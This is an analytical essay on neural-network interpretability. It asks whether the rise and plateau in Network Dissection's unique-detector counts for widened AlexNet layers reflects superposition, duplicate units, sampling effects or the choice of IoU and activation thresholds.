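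M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

The bracket equals 1 where unit k is above its activation threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Pixels with a value above one half form the predicted region. Choosing a single unit means setting all the other weights to zero. The researchers learned the weights on one set of Broden images and calculated the IoU on another, so the combination couldn't outscore a single unit just by fitting the labels used in training.

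At conv5, the combination matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of the 682 concepts that have outlines. For the easier task of deciding whether a concept is anywhere in the picture, the figure was 88.1%. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects, for which the weights were hard to learn. The best results at outlining took about eight units for parts and materials, sixteen for objects and 128 for colours. (*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, a 2023 paper on vision networks, still uses the sixteen-unit version as a baseline alongside single-unit Network Dissection.)

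So a wider layer can gain a unique detector without the network learning a new concept. Suppose that sixteen units in the 256-unit layer jointly encode lamps, and that the best of them has an IoU of 0.03. If one unit in the 768-unit layer responds to lamps with an IoU of 0.05, the number of unique detectors rises by one, although both networks could find lamps and the wider one has only moved them onto a single unit. AlexNet-GAP-Wide fits this reading, since its many additional detectors did not make it more accurate. This is only weak support, because removing the fully connected layers may have lowered its accuracy and hidden a benefit from new concepts.

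Networks trained without human labels provide better support. Bau and colleagues had found relatively few object detectors in them. When Fong and Vedaldi replaced the best single unit with a combination of units, performance improved five to six times in these networks, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels. A network can therefore have few detectors partly because it spreads its concepts over many units.

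But *Net2Vec* doesn't show that the spreading is superposition. Rotated features would also need several units each, even in a layer with enough units to give every feature its own. And a unit shared by several concepts can still represent a single coherent feature. One conv5 unit outlined sheep, horses and cows well, and seems to respond to the torsos of such animals, a feature that has no label of its own. Fong and Vedaldi compared different architectures and training sets, but not different widths of the same network, so their results can't show whether concepts become less spread out as a layer widens.

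### Measurements in networks of different width

The AlexNet studies didn't measure superposition at any width, and detector counts can't substitute for that measurement. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that unit labels don't show how many features a layer represents or how their directions are arranged. For example, a conv5 layer with 64 unique detectors might represent 64 features or 640.

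Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features without using a list of concepts. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a larger dictionary. If p_i is entry i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features F and the amount of superposition ψ in a layer of N units are

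F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

ψ = F/N

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, while entries that are rarely active add little to F. In a layer of two units, F = 4 would give ψ = 2. A ψ above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has units. On toy models, where the amount of superposition is known, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to study how superposition responds to adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. They tested convolutional networks with 8 to 64 filters, trained on handwritten digits, and versions of ResNet-18 from a quarter of the usual width to double it, trained on small photographs. The narrowest networks lost effective features under adversarial training, and the widest gained them. In the later layers of the full-width ResNet-18, the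 number of effective features grew to as much as four times the original, but at a quarter of the width this growth disappeared.

These results complicate the argument that width relieves superposition. Adversarial training doesn't change a network's number of units, so ψ rises whenever the number of effective features does. The wide networks represented additional features, as the toy model predicts when useful features are plentiful. But they did so under adversarial training, and the AlexNets had ordinary training. Bereska and colleagues report each change relative to the same network without adversarial training, so their results don't show how superposition varies with width, which could resolve the question.

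In another experiment, on small fully connected networks, dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. The standard AlexNet has dropout in its fully connected layers, while AlexNet-GAP-Wide has none. If that dropout also affects conv5, its absence could change the amount of superposition in conv5 regardless of width.

Bereska and colleagues give the sparse autoencoder four times as many dictionary entries as the layer has units. For AlexNet, that would mean 1,024 entries for a 256-unit conv5 and 3,072 for a 768-unit one. The number of effective features can grow with the dictionary, so part of any difference between the two layers could come from the larger dictionary. On an artificial task with a known structure, the number stopped growing with the dictionary once the autoencoder's sparsity penalty was strong enough. A comparison of AlexNets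 would need the same check at each width.

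## The case that the added units are duplicates

A wide layer may contain several copies of a unit that a narrow layer has only once. Exact copies of a detector raise the total number of detectors but not the number of unique detectors.

An exact copy need not change the network's output either. In AlexNet-GAP-Wide, two identical grass units, each with a weight of 0.3 for the category "park", contribute as much to the park score as one grass unit with a weight of 0.6. Such copies don't change accuracy, which fits with the finding that the widened network is nearly as accurate as the standard AlexNet.

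Exact copies would also explain the plateau, if most of the units beyond the first 768 are copies. But they can't explain the earlier gain, because adding 512 exact copies to a layer with 64 unique detectors still leaves it with 64.

Duplicates probably became more common in the wider layer. Judging from the axes of the published chart, the 768-unit layer had between 300 and 400 total detectors and between 100 and 120 unique ones. That is 2.5 to 4 detectors per concept, compared with 1.6 in the 256-unit layer. By this rough estimate, between a quarter and a half of the 512 extra units were additional detectors for concepts the layer already covered.

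### How near-duplicates can add concepts

Near-exact copies can raise the number of unique detectors, because Network Dissection keeps only the top label for each unit. In the earlier example, the grass unit's mask covers 5,000 pixels, including 2,000 of the 20,000 grass pixels, so its IoU for "grass" is 0.087. If 8,000 pixels carry the label "field" and the mask covers 1,000 of them, the unit's IoU for "field" is 1,000 / 12,000, or 0.083, and it counts as a grass detector.

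Suppose a wider layer has a second unit whose mask is the same size and differs only in covering 1,900 grass pixels instead of 2,000. Its IoU for "grass" is 1,900 / 23,100, or 0.082. Its IoU for "field" is slightly higher, so it counts as a "field" detector. The layer then has two unique detectors, although their masks are almost the same.

Something like this happens in real layers. For example, "skyscraper" counts as two concepts in the 64-concept listing from MIT CSAIL.

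That listing comes from one of several snapshots of the same AlexNet during training, and small changes between snapshots can also give a unit a different label. Unit 138 is a detector for "mountain snowy" in that listing and for "mountain" in another late snapshot from MIT CSAIL, with an IoU of 0.14 in both. If the two versions of unit 138 were two units of one layer, the layer would have a detector for each label.

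Of the 96 units that are detectors in both snapshots, six have a different label. Unit 138 is one of them, and the labels of the other five change from "sofa" to "seat cushion", "honeycombed" to "grid", "banded" to "lined", "mountain" to "tree" and "road" to "ceiling". Among the new labels, only "seat cushion" is one that no other detector in the layer has in the snapshot with 64 concepts.

If near-copies in a wide layer differ about as much as these snapshots do, relabelling can't explain much of the gain. The 768-unit layer may have had 200 to 300 more total detectors than the 256-unit one. At a rate of six in 96, only 12 to 19 of those would have a different label from the unit they resemble, and other units in the layer might already have most of those labels. The gain in unique detectors was probably at least 36. But two units that started from separate random weights may differ more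 than one unit does between two late points in training, so relabelling could explain more of the gain.

### Duplicates in a layer of constant width

The number of duplicates can also change a lot at a fixed width. MIT CSAIL reports that after 12,164 training iterations on Places205, 88 of the 256 conv5 units in the standard AlexNet were detectors, but they covered only 29 concepts, or 3.0 units per concept. The listing with 102 detectors and 64 concepts, or 1.6 units per concept, comes from the same network after 1,200,818 iterations. The number of detectors rose by 16%, while the number of concepts they covered more than doubled.

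The table shows the ten concepts that had the most duplicates in the two snapshots taken together.

| Concept | Detectors after 12,164 iterations | Detectors after 1,200,818 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | 6 |
| Mountain snowy | 10 | 1 |
| Sky | 9 | 0 |
| Banded | 9 | 3 |
| Road | 5 | 4 |
| Ceiling | 5 | 1 |
| Lined | 4 | 1 |
| Tree | 3 | 5 |
| Grid | 3 | 4 |
| Water | 3 | 3 |

Most of these are large, visually simple things such as sky and grass, or plain patterns. The four most common labels accounted for 38 of the 88 detectors early in training and 19 of 102 in the later snapshot.

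Other layers have even more duplicates. An MIT CSAIL listing for a conv4 layer early in training has 166 detectors among 384 units, but they cover just 20 concepts, and at least 19 of the units detect grass. Duplication also varies with the training task. For an AlexNet trained on a different task, with the usual 256 units at conv5, MIT CSAIL lists 60 detectors for 16 concepts, and at least ten of the detectors are for "lined".

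Each unit in the Places205 network has the same number in every snapshot, so we can trace what happened to the duplicates. All five early road units remained detectors, but only two still detected roads. Of the other three, one now detected airplanes, one sidewalks and one a honeycomb texture. Zhou and colleagues describe the airplane unit in their account of training, along with another unit that detected roads before it detected cars.

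Most of the duplicates did not turn into detectors for new concepts. Of the 38 units that had the four most common labels in the earlier snapshot, nine kept their label, seven became detectors for something else and 22 fell below the IoU threshold. The later snapshot covers 39 concepts that the earlier one lacks. For 28 of these, every detector is a unit that had not passed the threshold before. Each of the other 11 has at least one detector that had, either a former duplicate or another early detector.

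These counts come from a single network, and a 2,048-unit layer might develop differently. But they show that a layer can have many duplicates because it has had little training rather than because it has run out of concepts to detect. This makes it more plausible that short training contributed to the plateau.

### Prunable and redundant units

Researchers who study why wide networks work well have looked for unneeded units directly, without concept labels. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of image classifier with between a quarter and four times the usual number of units, and looked for two kinds of unit that a narrower network could do without.

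A unit is prunable if the network can lose it with little effect on its answers. Casper and colleagues estimated how many randomly chosen units they could silence while at least 80% of the test images kept the same predicted category. A unit is redundant if its activation is roughly a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. To count redundant units, they calculated how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. If 40 directions are enough for a layer of 100 units, 60 units are redundant.

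Doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units and the number of redundant units in all but two cases. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3, a large image classifier, and prunable units in a ResNet that learned randomly assigned labels. In one experiment the researchers widened only one layer of Inception-v3, much as Bau and colleagues did with conv5, and the extra prunable and redundant units appeared only in that layer.

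This supports the duplicate explanation less strongly than it first appears to, because the number of units that the network needs also increased, just more slowly. Casper and colleagues point out that most of the new units can still be useful if the narrow network had few redundant units. Suppose that 10 of a layer's 100 units are redundant and that doubling the width triples that number. The layer then has 30 redundant units and 170 others, so it has gained 20 redundant units and 80 others that could detect new concepts.

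Redundant units also differ from duplicate detectors. A unit whose activation is half that of a grass unit plus half that of a car unit is redundant, but it is not a copy of either. Two units can share the label "grass" without being redundant if one responds to lawns and the other to tall grass in a meadow, because you can't calculate one activation from the other.

Prunable units might even add concepts. Casper and colleagues describe a way to double the width of a layer by adding units whose activations are unrelated to those of the existing units, and giving the new units weights of zero in the next layer. The network's output, and therefore its accuracy, stays exactly the same, but some of the new units could match Broden concepts and raise the number of unique detectors. This is a constructed example, and trained networks may not contain many such units.

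Casper and colleagues also tested whether unneeded units make wide networks harder to interpret. For eight units in each of several layers, they generated images that activate the unit as strongly as possible, and they treated smoother images as a sign of a more interpretable unit. They found no consistent trend. In ResNet18, the narrow network's images were smoother than the wide network's in the last block of layers, with about 12% less difference between neighbouring pixels, but there was no clear evidence of this in the first three blocks. Smoothness is a crude measure and eight units are a small sample, so this result neither supports nor seriously contradicts the AlexNet result.

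### Clones in the last hidden layer

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues give a more specific account of redundancy in wide layers. They studied the last hidden layer of trained networks, the one just before the output. They kept a random subset of its units, silenced the rest and measured the error without retraining, repeating this 500 times for each subset size.

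Above a certain size, a random subset of the layer's units still classified almost all the training images correctly. A linear formula could also reconstruct the whole layer's activations from the subset almost perfectly, with errors that looked like independent random noise. The researchers call such a subset a clone. The number of clones in the table is the layer's width divided by the approximate size of a clone.

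| Training data | Units in the last hidden layer | Approximate size of a clone | Number of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 512 | 50 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 categories | 512 | 100 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 categories | 1,024 | 200 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 8,192 | None found | 0 |

Once a layer is wide enough to contain clones, its test error falls roughly as

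error(W) − error_∞ ∝ W^(−1/2)

where W is the number of units and error_∞ is the error of an average over many networks of the widest size. Quadrupling the width halves the remaining error, just as averaging four times as many independent measurements halves the random error of an average. In this account, extra units first represent new features, and past a critical width they repeat features that the layer already has. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents the same account.

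This version of the duplicate explanation is the most promising because it predicts that the number of unique detectors will rise and then plateau. But the rise comes from new features rather than duplicates.

The widened AlexNets probably don't meet the conditions for clones. Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks that made almost no errors on their training data and were trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Their widest ImageNet network, a ResNet50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones. Half of its units were not enough to reconstruct the whole layer. AlexNet is right about half the time on new photographs, so it is unlikely to classify nearly all of its training photographs correctly.

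Bau and colleagues found the plateau when they widened only conv5. When Doimo and colleagues similarly widened only the last layer of a network that was too narrow to fit its training data, that layer did not become redundant. Clones could appear, however, when only the earlier layers were widened. If the same holds for AlexNet, the 2,048-unit conv5 layer should not consist of clones, though it could still contain many individual units that resemble one another.

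A clone is a group of units, and two clones can contain the same information without containing the same detectors. One clone might have a unit for grass and another for sky, while a second clone has a unit for their sum and another for their difference. Each pair can be calculated from the other, but their labels need not match. Units in the second clone might match no concept, or a concept that the first clone lacks, such as "field".

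### Units with the same label can differ

The number of duplicate detectors probably overstates how many units are really copies. Exact copies would have the same IoU, but units with the same label often have quite different IoUs. In the later snapshot of the Places205 network, the two car units have IoUs of 0.19 and 0.05. Every unit has the same total active area. If the two units' masks also cover the same number of pixels in the images that count towards the score, the better unit covers about 3.4 times as many car pixels as the other, and the other misses at least 70% of them.

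The two units might differ only in how well they detect cars. But they could also respond to different kinds of car or different parts of a car, which Broden's labels can't always distinguish. Broden's labels ignore position, so a unit for left legs and a unit for right legs would both be labeled "leg" and count as duplicates. Zhou and colleagues mention a related problem with very specific units. A unit for the legs of wooden stools, for example, might get a low IoU for "chair" and not count as a detector.

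Zhou and colleagues compared the two best units for several objects in networks trained on Places365 and found that units for the same object varied in appearance, even within a single network. Such units can also differ in score. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues show two house units from ResNet-152 with IoUs of 0.142 and 0.087, and two train units with 0.293 and 0.255. They picked these by hand as examples of good detectors, so the scores don't show how much units with the same label usually differ.

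For each object that ResNet-152 detects, Zhou and colleagues compared the number of units that detect it with the average IoU of those units. The correlation was weakly positive (r = 0.08), so the number of units accounts for less than 1% of the variation in average IoU. If most of the extra units for an object were poor versions of one good detector, objects with many detectors should have a lower average IoU, but they do not.

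But the correlation can't show whether the units for one object are copies of each other, because it uses their average IoU, which is the same for two units scoring 0.19 and 0.05 as for two scoring 0.12. Even two units with equal scores may not be copies, since they can cover the same number of car pixels in entirely different photographs. To find out, researchers would have to compare the activation maps of units that share a label.

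## The case that more units give more chances to match a label

A wide layer might cover more concepts simply because it has more units, just as a large school covers more birthdays than a small one. If every unit has some chance of ending up with the label "lamp", a layer with three times as many units is more likely to contain a lamp detector. The number of unique detectors then rises with width even though each unit is no more interpretable than before. Duplicates also become more common.

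### The expected number of unique detectors

In the simplest version of the argument, each unit is a random draw that becomes a detector for concept c with probability q_c. This probability is the same for every unit and doesn't depend on the layer's width or on what the other units detect.

A single unit fails to get the label c with probability 1 − q_c, so all n units in a layer fail with probability (1 − q_c)^n. The layer therefore has at least one detector for c with probability 1 − (1 − q_c)^n. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of unique detectors, U:

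E[U] = Σ_c [1 − (1 − q_c)^n]

(The concepts compete for the same units, so they are not independent of one another, but expected values add up anyway.)

Two invented cases illustrate this formula. In both, a unit has a 42% chance of being a detector, close to the 40% in the 256-unit listing with 64 concepts. The first case has 100 concepts with a probability of 0.42% each. The second has 40 common concepts with a probability of 0.8% each and 200 rare ones with 0.05% each.

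| Units | Expected total detectors | Unique detectors, 100 equally likely concepts | Unique detectors, 40 common and 200 rare concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 108 | 66 | 59 |
| 768 | 323 | 96 | 104 |
| 1,024 | 430 | 99 | 120 |
| 2,048 | 860 | 100 | 168 |

The first case looks a lot like the AlexNet result. Tripling the width from 256 to 768 units adds 30 concepts, and widening further to 2,048 adds only four more. In the second case, the number of concepts keeps rising, because at 768 units the layer has matched nearly all the common concepts but only about 64 of the 200 rare ones.

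Nothing about the units changes from one row to the next, so the shape of the curve alone can't show that widening a layer changes its units. The unique-detector ratio can't show this either. In the first case, it falls from 0.26 at 256 units to 0.05 at 2,048 even though the units don't change, so AlexNet's falling ratio is no evidence that the wider layer's units are worse.

Random sampling could explain all of AlexNet's gain, according to a rough estimate from the 256-unit listing. Of the 64 concepts in that listing, 42 have only one detector, so removing a random unit would eliminate a concept in 42 cases out of 256, or 16% of the time. If further units came from the same distribution, the first of them would add a new concept with about the same probability. At that rate, 512 extra units would add 84 concepts. The real rate must fall as the layer runs out of new concepts, but the gain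 in AlexNet was at most 56 by the earlier estimate.

The plateau is harder to explain this way. A plateau requires a limited pool of concepts without a long tail of rare ones, and the formula doesn't explain why the pool would be limited.

### Are units really like random draws?

The units of a layer train together, so they are not independent draws. If one unit already detects beds, a second bed detector may do little to reduce the network's errors, and training may push the second unit towards something else. A layer would then cover more concepts than the same number of independent draws would.

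The probabilities of a unit matching each label can also change, as they did when the Places205 network went from 29 concepts to 64 during training at a fixed width. MIT CSAIL lists 99 detectors for 61 concepts in a later snapshot, after 2,400,818 iterations, so training evidently changed the probabilities a lot at first and little towards the end. Width might change them too, for example by reducing superposition, in which case a gain in unique detectors would partly reflect better units.

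In the first invented case, the number of concepts detected at 256 units has a standard deviation of about 4, so two layers of that width would typically differ by around six concepts by chance alone. Bau and colleagues found "similar" counts when they repeated training, which is compatible with this estimate but too vague to test it.

### Comparing layers at equal size

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of insect species in two forests after catching 1,000 insects in one and 200 in the other. A common remedy, called rarefaction, is to draw 200 insects at random from the larger catch, count the species among them, and average the count over many draws. For a network, this means drawing 256 units at random from the wide layer, counting the unique detectors among them, and comparing the average over many draws with the narrow layer's count.

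There is also an exact formula for the average. Let N be the number of units in the wide layer, N_c the number that detect concept c, and m the number of units in each draw. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, a draw misses concept c with probability C(N − N_c, m) / C(N, m), and so

average unique detectors = Σ_c [1 − C(N − N_c, m) / C(N, m)]

With m = 128, the formula gives about 39 concepts for the 256-unit listing. Going from a random half of the layer to the whole layer therefore adds about 25 concepts, even though the units in that half don't change.

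For a wide layer, the answer depends on how the detectors are spread over the concepts. For example, two hypothetical layers of 768 units could each have 300 detectors covering 110 distinct concepts, but spread those detectors differently.

| Number of concepts with 1, 2, 3 and 7 detectors | Average unique detectors in 256 random units |
|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20 and 20 | 63 |
| 0, 30, 80 and 0 | 73 |

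The narrow layer covers 64 concepts. In the first wide layer, an average group of 256 units covers no more than that, so the larger number of units explains the whole gain. In the second wide layer, an average group of 256 covers nine more concepts than the narrow layer, which suggests that the units themselves are different. An average well below 64 would mean that the wide layer's units duplicate concepts more than random draws from the narrow layer's distribution would.

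The published charts can't distinguish these cases, because they show totals without the number of detectors for each concept. Neither paper reports a comparison at equal size, but making one may not require any new training. Bau and colleagues list AlexNet-GAP-Wide among the results on their website, and MIT CSAIL has published the label of every unit for other networks on that list. With those labels for the wide network, the calculation would take a few minutes, though the result would still include any effect of the change to pooling.

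One could also compare equal numbers of detectors instead of equal numbers of units. This removes any difference in the share of units that pass the IoU threshold and leaves only the variety of their labels. The training snapshots show that this comparison can reveal a real difference. In the early snapshot, 88 detectors cover 29 concepts, while 88 detectors drawn at random from the 102 in the later snapshot cover about 58 on average. The early layer's labels were therefore much less varied, and having slightly fewer detectors explains very little of the gap.

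Many random draws average out the variation from which units are picked for the group, but not the variation between training runs. With a typical difference of six concepts between two trained layers, 73 against 64 would be suggestive at best, and a firm answer would require several networks of each width.

Bau and colleagues also list four repeats of the Places205 network, each with different random starting weights. Three of them together have 768 conv5 units, none of which trained in a wide layer. Counting the different concepts that these 768 units match would show the effect of having more units without widening the layer, though a fair comparison would need a wide network trained on Places205 too.

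### How many labels do arbitrary units get?

In a cruder form of the sampling argument, almost any unit will match something on a list of 1,197 concepts, whatever the network has learned. Three controls provide evidence about this claim, and the best known is the rotation experiment.

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that interpretable concepts appear in most directions of a layer's representation, so looking at single units is no better than looking at random combinations of them. The second is that training aligns concepts with individual units. The first was the default because an earlier group had found no difference between single units and random combinations.

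To test it, they took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on Places205 and replaced them with 256 mixtures:

b_k = Σ_j Q_kj a_j

Here a_j is the activation of the original unit j, b_k is the activation of the new unit k, and Q is a random rotation, with every rotation equally likely. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. A network can also learn to use the rotated representation. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers after conv5, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated representation and 51.9% with the original.

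The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, which leaves about 13 if the original had about 64. The count fell steadily as the rotation approached the full one. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. The count dropped in both, and it dropped more in the Places365 network, which started with more detectors.

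So most of the labels in a trained layer would not match just any unit. But a fifth of the unique detectors survived rotation, so a wide layer could pick up some concepts merely by having more directions. In an MIT CSAIL listing for conv4 of a rotated AlexNet, the detectors are mostly for textures. The listing has 49 detectors among 384 units, covering 17 concepts. Twenty-two of the detectors are for "grid" and seven for "perforated", and only eight have a label that isn't a texture. The objects are trees, grass, roads, cars and skyscrapers.

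The second control is a network that has barely started to train. After nine iterations, or 2,304 images, MIT CSAIL already lists 55 of AlexNet's 384 conv3 units as detectors, for ten concepts. Thirty-seven of the detectors are for "chequered" and six are for "zigzagged". Four detect sky, two of them with an IoU of 0.09, more than twice the threshold. The network had probably not learned what a sky is by then. A filter with nearly random weights can respond to large bright areas or to strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels, and that is apparently enough to match some labels. A trained conv3 layer has nearly twice as many detectors (101) for nearly four times as many concepts (38).

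An untrained network would be a cleaner control. Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights in their table of tested networks and on their website. But neither paper's text says how many detectors, total or unique, that network has, so the conv3 layer after nine iterations is the closest available substitute.

These listings also give a rough estimate of how many concepts arbitrary units would add to a wider layer. In the rotated conv4 layer, 12 of the 17 concepts have a single detector, so another unit of the same kind would add a new concept about 3% of the time. The barely trained conv3 layer has six such concepts, which gives a rate of 1.6%. At these rates, 512 extra units would add at most 16 concepts to the conv4 layer and eight to the conv3 layer, compared with a gain in AlexNet of probably at least 36. The comparison is loose because the layers differ, but it suggests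 that matches by arbitrary units explain less than half of the gain.

That refutes most of the crude argument, but not the better version, which is about trained units. If training gives each unit a 42% chance of becoming a detector, and the detectors have varied labels, 768 units will still cover more concepts than 256.

### Which network is the most interpretable?

Zhou and colleagues caution that the count might favour large networks, but they do not estimate the size of this effect or correct for it, so their ranking of architectures may partly reflect network size.

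The table lists the networks' ranking by unique detectors alongside the widths of their layers in the standard designs. The widths differ by a factor of more than eight, and VGG has the most unique detectors per unit.

| Network | Units in the last convolutional layer | Rank by unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | 4 |
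| AlexNet | 256 | 5 |

If all units came from one distribution, a wider layer would always have a higher expected number of unique detectors and a lower expected ratio of unique detectors to units. But VGG has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet, even though its layer has half as many units. It also has a higher ratio than AlexNet, whose layer is half as wide. Width therefore can't explain the whole ranking, and VGG's units must differ from those of the other two networks.

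ResNet's lead over VGG could come from having four times as many units. ResNet has more concept detectors in total but a lower ratio of detectors to units, as we would expect from more draws of the same kind. Without a comparison at equal size, we can't tell whether ResNet's units are more interpretable than VGG's or just more numerous.

For the networks trained on places, we can partly correct for the number of units using the object counts given earlier (774 detectors for 84 objects in ResNet, 81 for 40 in AlexNet). A random 256 of ResNet's 2,048 units, matching AlexNet's 256, would contain about 97 object detectors on average. They would cover the most objects if the 774 detectors were spread evenly, at about nine per object, but even then they would cover only about 59 objects on average. ResNet's larger number of units therefore accounts for at least 25 of the 44 objects by which it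 leads.

The detectors are probably spread very unevenly across objects. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critical review of such methods, reports that up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane". (It also says that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the IoU threshold, which is hard to reconcile with 774 object detectors among 2,048 units.) A more uneven spread lowers the average for 256 units, so the part of the lead due to size is probably larger than 25 objects.

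The gap is wider for the networks trained on ImageNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of workshop slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, lists 49 object detectors for 21 objects in AlexNet and 858 for 75 in ResNet, which appear to be the figures for these networks. The same correction leaves ResNet with at most 59 objects per 256 units, compared with AlexNet's 21. Because 59 is an upper limit, ResNet's real advantage per unit could be much smaller.

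Comparing layers of equal width avoids the problem and shows that the number of concepts matched depends on more than width. VGG's conv5_1 and conv5_3 both have 512 units. Using the updated method, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that units in conv5_1 match 70 concepts, made up of 28 objects, 25 parts, nine materials and eight colours. Units in conv5_3, two layers later, match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours, for a total of 93 concepts, a third more than conv5_1 with the same number of chances to match them.

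## The case that the concept dataset and thresholds shape the count

Bau and colleagues scored narrow and wide layers with the same dataset and the same two thresholds. These choices could still help explain a difference between the layers, because the same rule can affect a 2,048-unit layer and a 256-unit layer differently. For example, a short list of concepts may limit the count in a layer with many detectors but hardly affect it in a layer with few.

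### Every added unit gets an equally large mask

Each unit has its own activation threshold, so even a very weak unit gets a mask of about the same total area as a strong one.

Network Dissection also scores a unit whether or not the rest of the network uses it. If a conv5 unit in AlexNet-GAP-Wide has weights close to zero for every scene category, the network would classify images just as well without it, but the program still compares the unit's mask with all 1,197 concepts. Widening the layer from 256 to 2,048 units raises the number of these comparisons from about 306,000 to 2.45 million, even if the extra units don't improve the network's classifications.

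(A unit that is almost always silent is a special case. If its activation is above zero at fewer than 0.5% of locations, its threshold falls to zero, and the published formula, taken literally, would then mark every pixel.)

Unused units seem to match concepts less well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* removed each of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer in turn and measured the loss of accuracy for each of 365 scene categories. Units that ranked among the four most important for many categories had higher IoUs than units that ranked that high for one category or none. If the same is true of a wide AlexNet, its unused units add fewer detectors than the same number of used units would. They can still add some, since the conv3 layer had 55 detectors after nine training iterations.

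The 0.5% level is itself a choice. Zhou and colleagues tried levels from 0.25% to 4% on the conv5 layer of a standard AlexNet. At looser levels, more units best matched colours and textures, while at a level tighter than 0.5% the method identified fewer objects. In one of their examples, the method distinguishes a unit sensitive to paintings from one sensitive to horses at 0.5%, but at loose levels the best match for both is the colour brown.

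A looser level could therefore produce an earlier plateau. Broden has only 11 colours and 47 textures, so if most units in a layer match colours and textures, widening it would soon add many duplicates and few new concepts. Zhou and colleagues tried the different levels only on the 256-unit layer, so it isn't known how far the plateau would move.

### Which concepts can pass the IoU threshold

Let m be the share of the scored pixels that a unit's mask covers, and p the share that a concept covers. Their overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and their union can't be smaller than the larger, so

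IoU ≤ min(m, p) / max(m, p)

With m = 0.005, an IoU above 0.04 is possible only if

0.0002 < p < 0.125

The upper limit rules out very common colours, as described earlier, and the lower limit rules out rare concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists 19,733 ADE images and 10,103 Pascal images in Broden, so object scores use nearly 30,000 images. Broden accepts any concept with at least ten examples. If a concept fills a tenth of the area in each of ten images, its share of the total area is 10 × 0.1 / 30,000, or about 0.00003. Even a unit whose mask included all of those pixels would have an IoU below 0.01.

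Widening the network cannot produce a detector for such a concept unless the unit's mask covers much less than 0.5% of the object images. A layer could therefore realistically match fewer than 1,197 concepts, though neither paper on the method gives the number. This makes a plateau more likely at large widths.

The same notation gives the score of a mask that has nothing to do with the concept. If the two are independent, they overlap in a share mp of the pixels, and

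IoU = mp / (m + p − mp) ≤ m

For m = 0.005, the expected score is at most 0.005, which is an eighth of the IoU threshold. The table shows how this changes with the activation threshold.

| Share of pixels in the mask | Concept sizes that can pass 0.04 | Score of an unrelated mask for a concept covering 20% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.01% to 6.25% | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.02% to 12.5% | 0.005 |
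| 1% | 0.04% to 25% | 0.010 |
| 4% | 0.16% to 100% | 0.034 |

With a threshold of 4%, an unrelated mask nearly meets the threshold for any common colour, so a slight preference for brown is enough for a unit to count as a "brown" detector. This probably explains much of what Zhou and colleagues found at the looser thresholds.

The share of pixels that the mask covers varies by category, although these figures were calculated as if it were constant. The 0.5% quota applies to the whole dataset, but the score for a texture uses only images with a texture label, roughly a tenth of Broden. If a unit is active only on those images, its mask can cover about 5% of their pixels.

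Texture labels are easier to get when a unit's mask covers more of the texture images. A typical texture covers about 2.1% of the pixels in those images. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, the unit needs 9.5 times as much overlap with the texture as an unrelated mask of the same size would have to pass the threshold. If the mask covers 5%, it needs only 2.6 times as much. That fits the earlier evidence that rotated and barely trained layers match mostly textures, and that human raters rejected texture labels more often than any other kind at conv5.

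Extra units with no clear meaning would therefore tend to get texture labels. They could raise the number of unique detectors at first, but there are only 47 textures, and the 256-unit layer with 64 unique detectors already covers 20 of them.

### Would another IoU threshold give the same result?

Bau and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, claim that changing the IoU threshold leaves the order of the networks stable. Neither paper shows the counts at any other threshold, for the wide networks or any others.

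IoUs published by other researchers allow a partial check. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365 twice, once with ADE and once with Pascal, and list the 123 units that passed the 0.04 threshold both times. These units have 57 different labels with ADE and 45 with Pascal. Raising the threshold to 0.05 would cut these counts by more than a fifth, to 44 and about 35, but the ratio between them would barely change. This supports the claim about order, although it compares two datasets rather than two networks.

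Changing the IoU threshold can reverse which of two networks has more detectors for a concept, as it does for buses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, give the IoU of every unit that Network Dissection labels "bus" in two versions of GoogLeNet. The version trained on ImageNet has 25 such units and the version trained on Places365 has 17. Raising the threshold to 0.075 would leave them with eight and ten. This is a single concept, and the numbers are total detectors rather than unique ones, so the reversal doesn't refute Bau and colleagues, but it does show that a stable order can't be assumed without evidence.

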